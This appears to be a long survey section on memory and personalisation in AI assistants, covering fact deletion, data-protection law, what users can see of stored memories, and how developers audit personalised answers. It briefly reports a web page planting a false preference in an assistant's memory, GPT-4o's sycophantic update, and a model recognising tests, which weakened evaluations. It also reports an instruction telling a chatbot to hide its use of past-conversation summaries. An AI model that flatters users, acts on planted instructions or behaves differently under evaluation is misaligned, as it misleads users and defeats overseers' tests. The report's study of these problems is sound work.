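Weighting passages by date makes old ones less likely to reach the context window but does not delete them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, points out that the old record is still stored and that the right question will retrieve it.

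### Facts that other messages give away

A system that deletes every statement of a fact may still keep enough evidence to infer it. Suppose Ana deletes the message "I'm vegetarian" but keeps three others, in which she asks for a substitute for chicken stock, asks how to get enough iron without meat, and complains that the canteen has only one dish she can eat. None of these messages states her diet, but together they make it fairly obvious.

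Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, define what a deletion has to achieve in such a case. Let D be the messages that state the fact, and let each set S contain just enough other messages to reveal it. A set X of deleted messages makes the assistant forget the fact if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S.

The user must delete every direct statement of the fact and at least one message from every combination that reveals it. Suppose Ana's three messages are e₁, e₂ and e₃, and the revealing combinations are {e₁, e₂} and {e₂, e₃}. Deleting e₂ and the original statement is enough. If she deletes e₁ instead of e₂, the second combination still reveals the fact.

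The benchmark contains 456 invented secrets in conversations of nearly 3,000 messages on average. About 16 different combinations of messages reveal each secret, though deleting three well-chosen messages usually breaks all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested what a model could recover through the memory system's own search, and what it could recover when given all the surviving evidence directly.

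After the researchers deleted the direct statements and everything derived from them, models given the remaining evidence still recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets. The researchers then had a model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 found by a search, which lowered recovery to between 39% and 76%, depending on the system and the model. Recovery stayed this high mainly because the search missed evidence that had little in common with the request, just as a search for restaurants misses Ana's remark about her knee.

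In the simplest system, which stores every message unchanged, the assistant revealed only 8% to 11% of the secrets after this clean-up, but the remaining messages still contained evidence for 41% to 46% of them. A user who tests a deletion by asking the assistant will therefore often get false reassurance. The assistant may still reveal the secret later, in response to a different question or after the system's search improves.

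The researchers designed every secret to leave evidence elsewhere, so the percentages don't apply to personal facts in general. Deleting the messages that contain a door code leaves little evidence of it, but a diet leaves so much that Ana would lose most of her recipes if she deleted it all.

### Following the copies

The systems in these tests have trouble finding what they should delete. One remedy is to record, for every text the model writes, which texts it had in front of it at the time. Ohrimenko uses such a record to define everything that may depend on a message m:

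Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′₁) ∪ Dep(m′₂) ∪ …

where m′₁, m′₂ and so on are the answers the model wrote with m in its context window. The software deletes m, those answers, the answers that drew on them, and so on. This catches paraphrases that no search for "vegetarian" would find. But in an ordinary chat, every answer has all the earlier messages in its context, so deleting the first message would delete every later answer. Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model only the most relevant earlier messages each time.

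*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) applies the same idea to a different danger, someone stealing the storage after the user has deleted a fact. Deleted text can survive in backups and in unused parts of a database. The researchers also found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a table of past changes.

Their system, Linera, encrypts every message and every note. It computes each note's key from the keys of all the texts the model had as input when it wrote the note. When the user deletes a message, the system destroys its ability to compute that message's key, and every note derived from the message becomes unreadable, including the copies in backups. In a test with 71 deleted secrets, an attacker who had all the files and the current keys recovered none with Linera. The attacker recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, and still recovered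 67 when each note had a separate key, because other notes repeated the secrets.

The price is that Linera also deletes notes that have nothing to do with the secret. If a model had f messages in view when it wrote a note, and users delete a random share p of all messages, the note survives with probability of about

(1 − p)^f.

Deleting 1% of messages leaves a note based on four messages with a 96% chance of survival (0.99⁴), and one based on 130 messages with a 27% chance (0.99¹³⁰). The measurements agree quite well with this formula, as the deletion destroyed 3.8% of notes written from four messages at a time and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions and earlier summaries. The system can write the lost notes again from the surviving messages, but this requires running the model again.

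Deleting a single fact about Ana is much harder in a long profile written from months of chats than in a list of small notes. The profile's sentence about her diet also mentions her move to Lyon, so deleting it would also erase the move until the system rewrote the profile.

### Removing a person from the weights

A separate adapter is easy to delete as a whole. LoRA adds BAv to the model's original computation, Wv, so removing the adapter restores Wv exactly. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) relies on the same property in an adapter that makes a model forget unwanted knowledge. Once the developer has added BA to W, they can no longer remove the adapter unless they kept a copy of BA or the original W.

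Removing one fact from an adapter is harder, because no particular number in it represents "vegetarian". The clean solution is to train a new adapter on the user's history without the unwanted records. This can be quick for one person, since the iPhone in Geyko and colleagues' experiments trained on short histories within minutes. But the developer has to keep Ana's old records to retrain without some of them, and the new adapter would learn much the same thing from the lentil recipes that remain.

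Researchers are also trying to remove facts without retraining the model from scratch. *U-CAN* (2026), which deals with recommendation systems, divides an adapter's training data into records to forget and records to keep. It looks for the parts of the network that respond more strongly to the records to forget, and weakens them according to how risky they seem and how important they are for other tasks. *MAAT* (2026) first trains known facts into adapters for two small models, so that the researchers know exactly what to remove. It then tests its method on 500 facts to forget and 500 to keep.

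Like the memory systems in BEMULA, such methods must remove what the user asked them to remove and nothing else. Success is harder to confirm when the information is stored in weights. Ana can at least search stored text for the word "vegetarian", but she or the developer can only check an adapter by asking the model questions, and MemCut's results show that a model's failure to answer is weak evidence that the information is gone.

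Training on many people's data at once also makes it harder to remove one person's influence. In P-DPO, the method tested in PRISM-X, each user has a few numbers of her own, but everyone's ratings also shape the shared weights θ′. If Ana deletes her numbers, the system stops adapting to her in particular, but her ratings still affect θ′. One person's ratings among 1,500 people's probably make very little difference, but the only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain the shared model without them. OPPU avoids the problem if Ana's records were not part of its first, shared stage of training, because then only her adapter depends on them.

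If the provider has also used Ana's chats to train the shared model, deleting her memories won't reverse that. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check whether a deleted fact remains in the weights of models designed to look facts up in an outside database. The researchers delete a fact from the database, then ask the model for it twice, once with the search on and once with it off. If the model still answers correctly with the search off, the fact may be in its weights. The paper's example is that Geri Halliwell is famous for the Spice Girls, which a model could have learned from many texts, but it is much less likely to have learned what Ana eats.

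### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access the personal data a company holds about them. They can also require the company to correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data (the right to rectification). In certain circumstances they can have data erased, for example when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as data the company has a legal duty to keep. The company normally has a month to respond to a request.

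Memory entries fall under these rules. Dash and colleagues classified 28% of the ChatGPT memories they studied as containing personal data under the GDPR's definition. The true share is probably higher, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. A note in Ana's account that she "prefers short answers" should count, as should one about her health.

The right to rectification fits Ana's problem better than the right to erasure. "Is vegetarian" was true in March but is inaccurate in August, so she can ask for it to be replaced with "eats fish but not meat". The March chat correctly records what she said at the time, so a company could reasonably argue that it has nothing to correct there. But an assistant that treats the chat as current will make the same mistake again.

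The law is harder to apply to a model's weights and to its inferences. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, concedes that correcting or erasing data in a model may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. Xie and colleagues note that deleting inferences drawn from other data is a recognised difficulty in data protection law. If a model has inferred Ana's diet from her recipes, she can ask the company to erase that inference, but the model can make it again as long as the recipes remain.

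Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require "functional deletion", meaning that deleted information can no longer be retrieved or affect later answers and actions. This is stricter than removing an entry from a list, and in their test, ChatGPT and Copilot did not achieve it within 48 hours. The standard behind Linera is stricter still, requiring that even someone who steals the company's storage and keys learn nothing about the deleted information.

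## What users can see of their own personalisation

Users can ask a company to correct a fact about them only if they know the company holds it. They can check the settings to see what the assistant has stored, and they may find links below an answer to the notes or chats used to produce it. To see how these changed the answer, they would also need the answer the model would have given without them.

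Suppose that in August a user in Lyon asks for a restaurant, and the assistant recommends five vegetarian places. Her settings contain "is vegetarian", and a link below the answer leads to her chat from March. She now knows what the assistant had stored and what it used. But she can't tell whether this changed the answer, because the assistant might recommend the same five places to anybody in Lyon.

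### From a full list to a summary

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users read the instructions they wrote and the chats they kept. The three differ in how much they show of the notes the software wrote.

ChatGPT users can read their saved memories in full as a list. From April 2025, ChatGPT could also draw on past chats, but what it learned from them did not appear in the list. Since June 2026, a newer system has shown users a summary of one large memory that it keeps revising. In its announcement, OpenAI promises "the highlights of what ChatGPT knows about you" and tells users who want more detail to "just chat with the model".

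OpenAI says on its current help page that the summary "does not necessarily include every detail or source that Memory can reference." The summary may omit details that are less relevant, that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually, or that are "unsuitable for the summary". OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. So if Ana's summary doesn't mention her diet, she can't conclude that the detail is gone from ChatGPT's memory.

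Users no longer get a complete list of saved memories, but ChatGPT's memory now goes out of date less often, at least in OpenAI's own tests. Some users can switch back to saved memories in the settings, but the list still won't include what ChatGPT picks up from old chats if they let it refer to those chats.

Claude has moved in the opposite direction, from a daily summary to separate topics. Anthropic says "Everything Claude remembers is listed under Topics." The deletion test by Jarin and colleagues is fairly consistent with this, since Claude revealed hardly any details from ordinary chats after both chats and memories had been deleted. But Anthropic's statement doesn't cover the old chats that Claude can search on paid plans. Ana might see no topic about her diet and still get a lentil recipe because Claude had found her message from March.

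Until November 2026, Gemini's settings page listed only what users had explicitly asked Gemini to save, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026), although it had been learning from past chats for more than a year. The new Memory summary covers both saved requests and what Gemini has learned from chats. Gemini generates the summary when the user opens the page, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*, so users see a model's account of the memory rather than the memory itself. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that the summary confused the reviewer's real interests with experiments he had run on Gemini, an error he could correct only because he could now see it.

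### What donated memories contained

A complete list also lets outsiders check what a system stores. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 donated entries and found that ChatGPT had written 96% of them without a detectable request. They found personal data in 28% of the entries, and 7% contained data that the GDPR protects more strongly, such as information about health or religion. Of the 65 people who had any entries, 91% had personal data among them and 54% had the more sensitive kind.

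Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries, but most of it was not very intimate. In nearly three quarters of these entries, the researchers found a "desire", a category that includes preferences and goals, so "Prefers vegetarian recipes" would count. Other entries were much more personal, such as one recording that the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

Most of the memory entries recorded what users had said. GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is plausible but not what the user said. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that weren't available to GPT-4o.

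The paper's more prominent figure, that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in the user's words, is weaker evidence. It measures how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the user's earlier messages and memories, and a long history contains most common words anyway. When each memory was compared only with the message that triggered it, the figure was 47%.

The donors were regular users recruited through a paid survey site. Almost all were in the United States or Europe, and 73% were men. People willing to give researchers their chats may also be less guarded than others. The results cover only saved memories and may not hold for the newer summary. However, a larger count closely matches the result on who starts an entry. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) attributes 4.64% of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates to a direct command from the user. It contrasts this with OpenAI's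 assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers. Users could still delete an entry afterwards.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool that predicts what ChatGPT would store from a message. Human raters found 78% to 84% of its predictions very similar to the real entries, depending on the version. The tool can then suggest a less revealing wording, for example by turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. Users can see the likely memory before ChatGPT stores it, but the safer wording gives the assistant less to personalise with.

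### What went into an answer

The companies describe these ways of showing which personal text the system used:

| Personal text | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | May appear under "Sources" | Nothing on the help page | "Your saved info" label |
| Memory entries | May appear under "Sources" | Nothing on the help page | "Your saved info" label |
| Profile | The chats, files or emails behind it may appear | Most users no longer have one | Nothing on the help pages |
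| Past chats | Link under "Sources" | Visible search, with links to the chats | "Previous chats" label |

Users can see Claude's use of past chats most clearly and its use of topics least clearly. Ana can watch Claude search for her March conversation and can then follow a link to it, but Anthropic describes no similar link for an answer that draws on a topic.

Gemini's labels show the kind of source used, so Ana may not be able to tell from "Your saved info" which of her entries affected the response. Google warns in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* that Gemini may display either label incorrectly. For Gmail, Photos and other connected services, Google promises in *Personal Intelligence* only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used.

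OpenAI warns that "Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response." Web search can make an influence hard to trace. ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a better search query, and OpenAI gives the example of using dietary preferences in a restaurant search. If ChatGPT adds "vegetarian" to a user's query, fish restaurants may never reach the context window. The user might see the memory listed among the sources but would not see which restaurants it excluded.

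The model can also state its assumptions in the answer. In OpenAI's photography example, ChatGPT begins by listing the equipment it assumes the user owns. An answer to Ana that began "Since you're vegetarian and live in Lyon" would let her correct the claim about her diet without opening any settings. But the model also generates this sentence, and may leave out a fact it used.

### What difference it made

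Suppose an assistant's memory of Ana contains "prefers brief answers" and she asks whether she can take two medicines together. If the short reply leaves out a warning, she can't tell from reading it that anything is missing, even if the preference is shown in her settings and under the answer.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that stored preferences can make a model leave out information that a decision depends on, without telling the user. To isolate this effect, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios and changed only the memory in each, keeping the facts and the question the same. In one condition, the user asks for a two-line summary of a web page that contains a line addressed to AI assistants. The model then writes notes for later, and the researchers check whether the page has planted a preference in them, since the model could then leave out information because of a preference the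 user never had.

None of the three companies describes a display that compares an answer with its unpersonalised version, although OpenAI published such pairs to advertise its memory system. Ana can make a rough comparison herself by asking the same question in a temporary ChatGPT chat set to "Unpersonalized". One pair of answers proves little, because the software picks words partly by chance. If the model includes a certain warning in 80% of its answers whether or not it has her notes, only the unpersonalised answer will contain it in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), and Ana would wrongly blame her notes for the missing warning. Repeating the question a few times each way helps, but few people will do this when choosing a restaurant.

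### Asking the assistant what it knows

OpenAI tells users they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini users can ask "Did you use any info from past chats". In both cases, the model generates the reply rather than copying it from the memory store.

The model can report only what it finds in its context window or through a search. If the software retrieves ten notes out of two hundred, the model can't list the other 190. When a user asks about an earlier answer, the software may retrieve different notes from the ones the model had when it wrote that answer. Even with the same notes, the model has no record of which one determined its choice, so it writes a plausible explanation.

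A developer can also instruct the model not to mention its sources. In the Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice, the chatbot was given a summary of earlier sessions and told, "Do not directly state that you have access to the Past Conversation Summary." Akbulut and colleagues gave the survey group's chatbot the same instruction about the questionnaire. They apparently wanted the personalisation to feel natural. For example, the chatbot was supposed to recommend the library as a quiet place to study without saying that the user likes quiet places.

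The same prompt told the model to name the personal facts it was using in its reasoning, the working text a model writes before its answer. So a developer can have a record of what the model used while the user gets a reply that doesn't mention it. The trial doesn't show that Gemini or any other product works this way. Participants noticed that the answers were personal, but the wording could make it hard to tell which fact a suggestion was based on.

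A user learns more about whether a fact is stored when the assistant names it than when it doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant names a user's knee operation 60% of the time if the fact is stored and 2% of the time, by guessing, if it isn't. If she starts out thinking that both cases are equally likely, hearing the operation named raises the probability that it is stored to 97% (0.60/0.62), while not hearing it lowers the probability only to 29% (0.40/1.38). A common fact, such as that she likes Italian food, is easier to guess, so hearing it named is much weaker evidence that it is stored.

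### What people think the assistant remembers

Users need a rough idea of how memory works to interpret any of these displays, and many don't have one. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some believed the memory lasted only until the conversation ended, while others thought the company added their chats to the training data. Others described something close to extraction, in which the model summarises a chat and keeps the important points. Many didn't know how it worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

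Someone who wrongly thinks that memory ends with the chat may confide more than she otherwise would. She may also open a new chat to make ChatGPT drop a wrong assumption, which the software then adds to the new chat. A person who wrongly believes that every chat trains the model may worry about strangers reading her secrets and overlook the profile in her own account.

The confusion is understandable because the products have changed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked a model to repeat a message from an earlier session, and the model replied that it kept nothing between interactions. A current assistant with memory might find the message, so whether the user's expectation is correct depends on the product. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) suggests replacing the question "does the model remember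 me?" with questions about where a system stores information, how long it keeps it and how it reuses it.

The interviewees were aged 19 to 27 and better educated than average. People with less technical knowledge may well understand even less. One interviewee complained that ChatGPT "won't tell you which memory was used". The newer list of sources partly fixes this.

### When the personal part is in the weights

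A provider that trains an adapter for Ana could include it in her data export, as a file of perhaps 8 megabytes. The file would contain everything that distinguishes her model from the shared one, but as numerical weights that she couldn't read. Asking the model what it had learned about her would help even less than it does when personalisation is stored as text, because the model would have no note about her to quote.

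The provider could still show her the records it trained the adapter on and the date of each update. If the last update was on 30 June, she would know that the adapter can't reflect that she started eating fish in July. If the records included forty lentil recipes, she could guess why the model keeps suggesting lentils. But she couldn't tell whether the adapter had learned that she likes lentils, that she likes cheap food, or both. The provider also couldn't show her all the data behind the shared stage of training, since much of it comes from other people.

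An adapter made by a hypernetwork is easier to explain because the system generates it from a summary that Ana could read. For a fully trained adapter, the provider could instead show her the model's answers with and without it. This comparison would show her more about the adapter's effect than ChatGPT's list of sources does. Users can therefore see more of the personalisation stored in weights than it first appears, though mostly what went into the weights and what comes out.

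### Reasons not to show everything

Users tend not to read long lists. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. In Dash and colleagues' study, the 65 donors who had any entries had an average of 32 each, which would take a few minutes to read, but a system that learns from years of chats and emails will hold far more. Zhang and colleagues also caution that more choices require more mental effort and can lead to "privacy fatigue", in which people stop bothering. This is a good reason to open with a short summary, but the full list should still be available, because a user who suspects an error needs to search everything.

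Seeing the inferences can be unpleasant. TechRadar's reviewer was taken aback by his summary even though he knew what to expect, and one interviewee compared having a system draw conclusions about her life to "running naked". But hiding a conclusion doesn't stop the assistant from acting on it. Other interviewees wanted to know what the system had inferred and to be able to delete it, and one wanted to see how confident it was. Marking "may be short of money" as a guess would make it less alarming and easier to dispute than listing it as a fact beside the user's address.

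The objection that other people might read the summary is harder to answer. Ana's chats about her health, her job and the quarrel with her sister may be scattered over hundreds of conversations. A good summary gathers what she said onto one page, sorted by subject, and anyone who picks up her unlocked laptop can read it in a minute. The company could ask for her password before opening the page, which would protect her without hiding anything from her. OpenAI already makes a similar distinction by leaving out memory sources when users share a conversation through a link.

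A password doesn't keep data from people who are entitled to it. On Claude's plans for organisations, owners can't view or edit a member's individual memories, but Anthropic includes memory entries in the exports that administrators can make. An employee who uses a work account to ask about her knee should therefore check both what Claude has stored about it and who else can obtain a copy.

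## How developers can test and audit personalised assistants

Ana asks whether her lentil stew contains enough iron, and the assistant replies that it contains as much as a steak. She can ask again in an unpersonalised chat and compare the two answers. The developer can start with the exact text the model received and rerun the request hundreds of times, changing the text slightly each time.

An audit can test whether stored information caused a particular answer, and whether personalisation makes answers worse across many users, including those who never noticed anything wrong.

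### Running the request again

To repeat the request, the developer needs a record of everything that shaped the answer: the version of the weights, the system prompt, the user context as the software inserted it, the conversation so far, the results of any web search, and the settings by which the software picks tokens. Suppose the record shows 30 memory entries. Let N be the full set of entries, and let f(S) be the probability of a bad answer when the context window contains only the entries in S and everything else stays the same. The effect of all her entries together is

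f(N) − f(∅),

where ∅ is the empty set. The effect of a single entry i is

f(N) − f(N ∖ {i}),

where N ∖ {i} means all the entries except i. Leaving out each entry once takes 31 conditions, one with the full set and 30 with an entry missing.

Because of chance, one answer per condition isn't enough. Say the assistant gets the iron wrong in 60% of its answers with all the entries, and in 30% without "believes lentils are as good a source of iron as steak". With 20 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

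√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.15,

so even a drop of 30 points is only twice its standard error. To detect a drop from 50% to 40% equally well, the developer needs about 200 answers per condition, or some 6,200 in all. Thirty comparisons also produce false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two harmless entries will seem to matter by chance, so the developer should repeat the test with new answers for any entry that stands out.

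Removing an entry also shortens the list and moves the entries below it up. To avoid this, the developer can replace the entry with an irrelevant note of the same length. Google DeepMind's trial suggested that the instructions around the list can change answers by themselves, so one test condition should keep those instructions and leave the list empty.

The developer can add text to the context window as well as remove it. If restoring the assistant's old correction about iron makes the answer correct, the model can use the correction and an earlier step must have lost it. Bensal and colleagues used a similar method to trace much of the sycophancy in MIST to extraction, varying the notes and the prompt around them separately.

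### Entries that act together

Removing one entry at a time can miss the cause altogether. Ana's store might contain both "is vegetarian" and "asks for vegetarian recipes", and either could be enough to stop the assistant from suggesting fish. In other cases, the model gives a bad answer only when it has two notes at once. For example, it might advise her to skip physiotherapy only if it knows both that she is short of money and that her knee feels better. These are the chances of a bad answer in the two extreme cases:

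| Entries in the context window | Either entry is enough | Both entries are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Only A | 100% | 0% |
| Only B | 100% | 0% |
| A and B | 100% | 100% |

If either of two entries, A and B, is enough to cause a bad answer, removing one leaves the other to cause it, so neither appears to have any effect. If the model gives the bad answer only when both entries are present, removing either one prevents it, so each appears to account for the whole effect.

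Testing every combination of memory entries would show which ones affect a response, but 30 entries have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Developers can feasibly test the removal of each of the 435 pairs. This would reveal the effect of two entries that duplicate each other, but not of three, because removing any two leaves the third in place.

A shorter procedure needs only 31 conditions. The developer removes the entries one at a time, in order, and tries the request after each removal, putting an entry back only if the bad answer disappears without it. With Ana's two notes about her diet, the developer would discard "is vegetarian", then find that the bad answer depends on "asks for vegetarian recipes" and keep that note. The entries left at the end are enough to produce the bad answer, but a different order may leave different entries, so the procedure finds one sufficient cause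 and not all of them. Some notes also prevent bad answers, as a note of the assistant's correction might, and removing them can complicate the result. A second pass through the remaining entries is a sensible check.

### When the evidence has changed

By the time a user complains about an answer, the profile behind it may no longer exist. OpenAI's dreaming process, for example, revises memory in the background. Developers who use such a process need a dated copy of the profile text inserted into the prompt, because replaying the request with the current profile shows only how the assistant would answer now.

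The model may have changed too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of its flagship model, warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those launched. The name of an older model, such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", therefore doesn't identify one fixed set of weights, so a log needs to record the exact version.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

Changes to the shared model can also combine in ways that testing each change separately misses. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

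The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training reward, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

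Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use prepared prompts instead of live users, and had experienced staff try the model. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing measures such as ratings and usage. The offline tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured approval, which flattery can increase.

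By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The original system prompt may have been part of the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update first launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour.

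OpenAI published two reports on sycophancy in GPT‑4o within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and doesn't mention memory. It presents personalisation as part of the remedy, promising users more control and a choice of default personalities. In the second, longer report, OpenAI wrote that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company gave no figures and described no test designed to find such evidence.

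A suitable test would have four conditions: the old model and the new one, each with and without users' memories. If g is the share of sycophantic answers, the update changed the effect of memory by

[g(new, memory) − g(new, none)] − [g(old, memory) − g(old, none)].

In an invented example, the rate is 60% for the new model with memory and 40% without it, compared with 25% and 20% for the old model. Memory adds 20 percentage points in the new model and 5 in the old one, so the update made its effect 15 points larger. Developers would have missed this if they had tested the new model only without memory, or tested memory only with the old model.

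OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B test results look good.

### What OpenAI has tested since

OpenAI introduced tests of emotional reliance and mental health with an update to ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. Its later tests use simulated users who hold long conversations with the model, because some problems emerge only after many exchanges. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well on these tests as the version before it, while GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But a simulated user who grows dependent during one long chat differs from a person whose profile already describes months of such chats.

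The Astra card's chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment describe no test that varies a user's memory entries, profile or custom instructions to see whether the answers become less safe. Some of the test conversations are based on real use and may include remembered text, but OpenAI reports no separate results for them.

Other tests in the card do depend on information about the user, including information from outside the current chat. OpenAI checks how the model treats people it knows or believes to be under 18, with the protections for that age group switched on. It also tests difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations.

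OpenAI's test of dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, comes closest to a test of memory. A dot works through a series of related tasks in one lasting environment, and its permissions often change between tasks without the user saying so. OpenAI found no severe breaches but did find moderate ones, a category that includes carrying information between unrelated tasks. The share of runs flagged for a moderate breach rose from 8.6% with seven tasks to 19.7% with twelve. If every task carried the same independent risk, the share with twelve tasks would have been about 14%. The larger increase may mean that accumulated material makes each new task riskier, but it may also be chance, since the text of the card doesn't give the number of runs.

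When OpenAI announced its 2026 memory system, it reported no tests of sycophancy or of irrelevant memories appearing in answers. The system's good recall results don't show how it would perform on such tests, because Pulipaka and colleagues found that the models best at using memories were not always the best at resisting their influence.

### Testing across many users

A developer can study a whole population by inventing thousands of users and asking the assistant the same questions with and without their profiles. Changing one attribute at a time shows how that attribute affects the answers. For example, two copies of Ana's profile could differ only in whether she hopes to get enough iron without meat. If the developer also wants to estimate how often the assistant fails in practice, each attribute must be about as common in the invented profiles as in real ones. PersistBench uses deliberately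 hard cases and the experiment by Jain and colleagues was small, so neither provides such an estimate.

Invented material may also be unconvincing. Bensal and colleagues asked people to rate the realism of 50 of MIST's science chats, 50 of its moral ones and 50 real conversations with chatbots. Most raters found 90% of the science chats, 76% of the moral ones and 94% of the real ones at least partly realistic. At least one of the four raters called a chat "very realistic" for 38% of the science chats, 82% of the moral ones and 96% of the real ones.

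Models can sometimes detect artificial material too. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined Astra before its release. At one high reasoning setting, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. An assistant that identifies a profile as invented might be more careful than it would be with Ana.

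Replaying real work reduces this problem. To test Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding assistant. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, with another model simulating the tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks. That isn't directly comparable with Apollo's figure, but it suggests that replayed work is harder to recognise as a test.

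A developer could use the same design to test memory by running each conversation with and without the user's context instead of with two models. The test would need many conversations, because at Astra's rate, 1,000 tasks would more often than not have revealed no serious misbehaviour. It would also need complete records. OpenAI could include only tasks whose conversation and workspace it could recover.

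Averages can hide serious harm to a minority. Imagine that 5% of answers are bad without memory. With memory, the rate falls to 4% for most people but rises to 20% for the one user in twenty whose notes contain a certain kind of mistaken belief. The overall rate becomes

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%,

so memory looks like a slight improvement even though some users get four times as many bad answers as before. The developer therefore has to compare results for different kinds of memory, and look closely at the worst group.

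### Analysing real use without exposing users

OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.5 produces forbidden content by using de-identified conversations that resemble its normal traffic. Removing names works less well for personalised chats, because the user context describes the person. Suppose that in a city of 500,000 people, one in 10,000 has moved there from Leeds this year and one in 100 has had a knee operation. If the two facts are independent, the expected number of people who fit both is about 0.5. A record containing both facts therefore probably identifies Ana even without her name.

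A company can instead have a model label the conversations and show its analysts only totals for large groups. But somebody still has to check the labels, because an analyst who sees only the totals can draw the wrong conclusion. In its tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI investigated a low score in the hate category and found that the cause was requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

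Random noise offers stronger protection. In a method called randomised response, the software tosses a coin for each answer. If it lands heads, the software records truthfully whether the answer was bad. If it lands tails, the software records the result of another toss. No single record proves anything about a user, but if the software marks a share q of all records as bad, the true rate p follows from

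q = p/2 + 1/4.

With 100,000 records and a true rate near 0.1%, the estimate of p has a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points. The developer could notice a common fault this way, but couldn't tell a rate of 0.063% from one of 0.135%.

### Keeping the evidence or deleting it

A log complete enough to replay a conversation contains personal information that the user may want to delete. If a user deletes a note about her knee but the developer keeps a copy of the context window, the developer still holds that information. If the developer deletes the copy too, nobody can establish whether the note caused a bad answer. Similarly, if logs are kept for only 30 days, the developer can't replay a conversation that a user complains about six weeks later.

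Developers have several ways to limit the conflict, but none removes it:

- The log can store a reference to each memory entry instead of its text. Deleting the entry then also removes it from the log, but makes the replay incomplete.
- The developer can run the tests promptly and keep only the result, for example that removing a health note halved the error rate. This reveals much less about Ana, but a later auditor can't check the work.
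- The company can ask a user who reports a bad answer whether it may keep that context window until the investigation ends. She then decides whether the evidence is worth the exposure.

Asking the user seems the fairest way to handle individual complaints. But it would be a poor way to measure sycophancy across all users, because people who enjoy a flattering answer are unlikely to report it.

An audit is also harder when the developer can't link records. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools for signs that the model is acting against its users' wishes, but some requests from other companies' software arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can check each of these requests but can't join them into a whole conversation. An auditor of memory would need to link records made months apart, such as an answer in August and a remark in March, and those linked records would amount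 to a history of the user.

### What outside auditors can reach

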